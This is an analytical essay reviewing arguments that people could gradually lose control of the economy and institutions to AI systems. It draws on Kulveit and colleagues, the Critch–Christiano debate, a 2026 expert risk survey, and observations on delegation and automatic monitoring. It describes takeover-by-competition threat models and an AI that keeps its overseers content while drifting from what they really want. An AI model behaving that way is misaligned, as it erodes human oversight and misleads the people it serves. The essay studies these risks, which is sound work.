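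People could lose influence over the economy even as they grow richer. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 14 per cent, consumers would spend twice as much as before, but their choices would direct a share of the economy only a fifth as large. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

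The third step is the hardest to test. Pensioners do little paid work but still have a good deal of political influence. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. No modern country has had an economy in which hardly anyone works, so nobody knows how much votes and savings would protect people on their own.

The first four steps don't require AI systems to interact. A single model sold by one company to every employer could replace just as many workers. Interaction arises mainly from competition between employers and links between institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a "multi-agent" risk because no single agent or event causes it. This classification is a matter of definition and doesn't show that people would be safer if everyone used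 a single system.

### Would a good adviser not warn its user?

Several readers of Critch's story, including Christiano, objected that it could happen only if the AI systems were badly misaligned. Suppose each company has an AI chief executive that honestly tries to do what the board wants. If it saw the company heading for disaster, it would warn the board. Board members need food and air too, so they would want to change course. Their AI could help them negotiate limits with other companies and check that everyone kept to them. Governments would have equally good AI advisers, and the few most powerful states could impose limits on companies and bargain with one another. On this view, researchers should concentrate on making each system serve its user, because well-informed people would then prevent the remaining problems.

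Christiano also doubted that looking after people would cost enough to matter in competition. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner reinvests. The average owner reinvests 99 per cent, but one owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. By the time the average owner's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the more generous owner's wealth has grown by a factor of

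10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900.

The generous owner still has about 69 per cent of their original share of the world's wealth. At that rate, competition would take an extremely long time to displace people.

Critch replied that the board itself would give up control. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its plans with the board. Rivals that skip these meetings close deals faster, so the board tells its AI to skip them too, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may get in the way. Warning the users of the restaurant-booking assistants wouldn't remove their incentive either, since each would still gain 0.7 from an extra booking after learning that it harmed the group.

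Supervision could also slow a firm's growth far more than generosity would. Suppose two firms start out equal, and the unsupervised one grows by 30 per cent a year while the supervised one grows by 10 per cent. After ten years, the unsupervised firm will be more than five times as large as the other. These growth rates are invented, and nobody knows how large the real difference would be. If it is small, Christiano's point holds, and boards can keep control without falling far behind.

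Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls add up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what the board wanted, and nobody corrected the losses, only 37 per cent would be left. Christiano answered that an AI is misaligned in a typical way if it keeps a board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

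They also disagree about whether people would agree on limits. Another critic thought the leading powers would, much as they have avoided nuclear war, because they are few and have a strong interest in survival. Critch feared that people would lose control in steps too small to make those powers' leaders negotiate. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between cultures to give up control leads to human extinction this century, and no more than about a 3 per cent chance of a world takeover by a single power. This rare direct comparison of the two routes favours the view that many systems are more dangerous, but the figures are one person's estimates from 2021 and are not based on a model.

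An adviser has to be competent as well as honest. Critch's post includes a story in which two countries set their weapons to retaliate automatically, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. An honest AI could have recommended this arrangement if it underestimated the danger. People have misjudged military systems before, so they might trust such a poor forecaster with nuclear weapons, though a critic would reply that nobody would.

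### Later arguments about resistance

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might notice they were losing control, but doubt that they could stop it, because the institutions they would use to set limits would be ceasing to depend on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would make further limits harder to pass. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would therefore not be enough to prevent the loss of control, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan that would. Their argument implies that limits are easiest to agree on early, while the economy still needs people.

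Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People can also organise against a technology, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. In a bank run, customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Fear of AI could likewise provoke resistance long before AI had replaced most workers. But Jedlička thinks the resulting conflict might itself be the greatest disruption.

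He is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss whether people would resist, but he is right that a trend can reverse. In 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the company paused the training of its most advanced models. However, both actions followed alarming incidents that people could see. A slow transfer of decisions may never produce such an incident, so these examples don't show that people would resist it in time.

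### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

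The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, then assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective ones.

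| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Loss of control had no category of its own. The closest categories were misalignment and dangerous capabilities, though dangerous capabilities also covers misuse by people. Multi-agent risks had a category, but experts did not rate it among the five most severe. They gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with practical measures in place. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race to develop and deploy AI, tied for the highest average severity. The experts were therefore more worried about the competitive pressure that drives Critch's story than about interactions between AI systems as such.

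Some of the experts connected reliance on AI with failures that spread. One thought the most vulnerable sectors were those "where AI is deeply embedded in critical decision-making". Another warned that AI failures in national security could have "cascading geopolitical consequences". A third said the concentration of power reinforces itself, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues add the gradual disempowerment argument that strikes, consumer choices and votes may count for less as AI replaces people. None of this compares a group of agents with a single one.

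The experts gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. It was less clear whether companies that supply computing power and data should also be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues note that more data would not settle this, because it depends on how much blame people attach to a distant cause. The diffusion of responsibility that Critch and Russell describe raises the same difficulty.

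Experts typically expected substantial harm but disagreed most sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, for which there is no track record. The ranking is also inexact, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the averages overlap widely, at 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics.

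A survey can show what specialists believe and where they disagree, but not how often a catastrophe will happen. Of 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed this one, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. A $100 billion loss could come from a cyberattack that left people fully in control of their AI. Five years may also be too short for a gradual loss of control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find security disasters easier to picture than slow social change. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

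### What people can already observe

People already delegate work to AI systems, but more in some fields than in others. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had handed only a small number of economic choices to automated systems, such as those for trading, logistics and product recommendations. Delegation has since grown faster in AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development by August 2026.

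Machines already act too fast for people to check everything they do. The steepest part of the 2010 crash was over in seconds, and people at Anthropic see only a tiny share of the transcripts that its automatic monitor flags. The company can still stop its agents, but its staff must rely on other software to know when to do so.

There is much less evidence that people can no longer manage without these systems. German petrol stations, for example, seem to have kept their pricing software for profit rather than out of need. A self-sufficient web of automated companies and an economy that hardly needs human labour are both still forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of the American economy has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century. A lasting fall would support their argument, but the warning would come late, after employers had already replaced many people.

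Organisations could look for earlier signs of losing control by practising without AI. The hospital that uses a program for its staff rota could have people draw it up by hand for one week each year, and record how long it takes and how many shifts go unfilled. If the results got worse every year, the hospital would know that it was losing the ability to switch the program off, and it would still have staff who could teach the others to draw up the rota.
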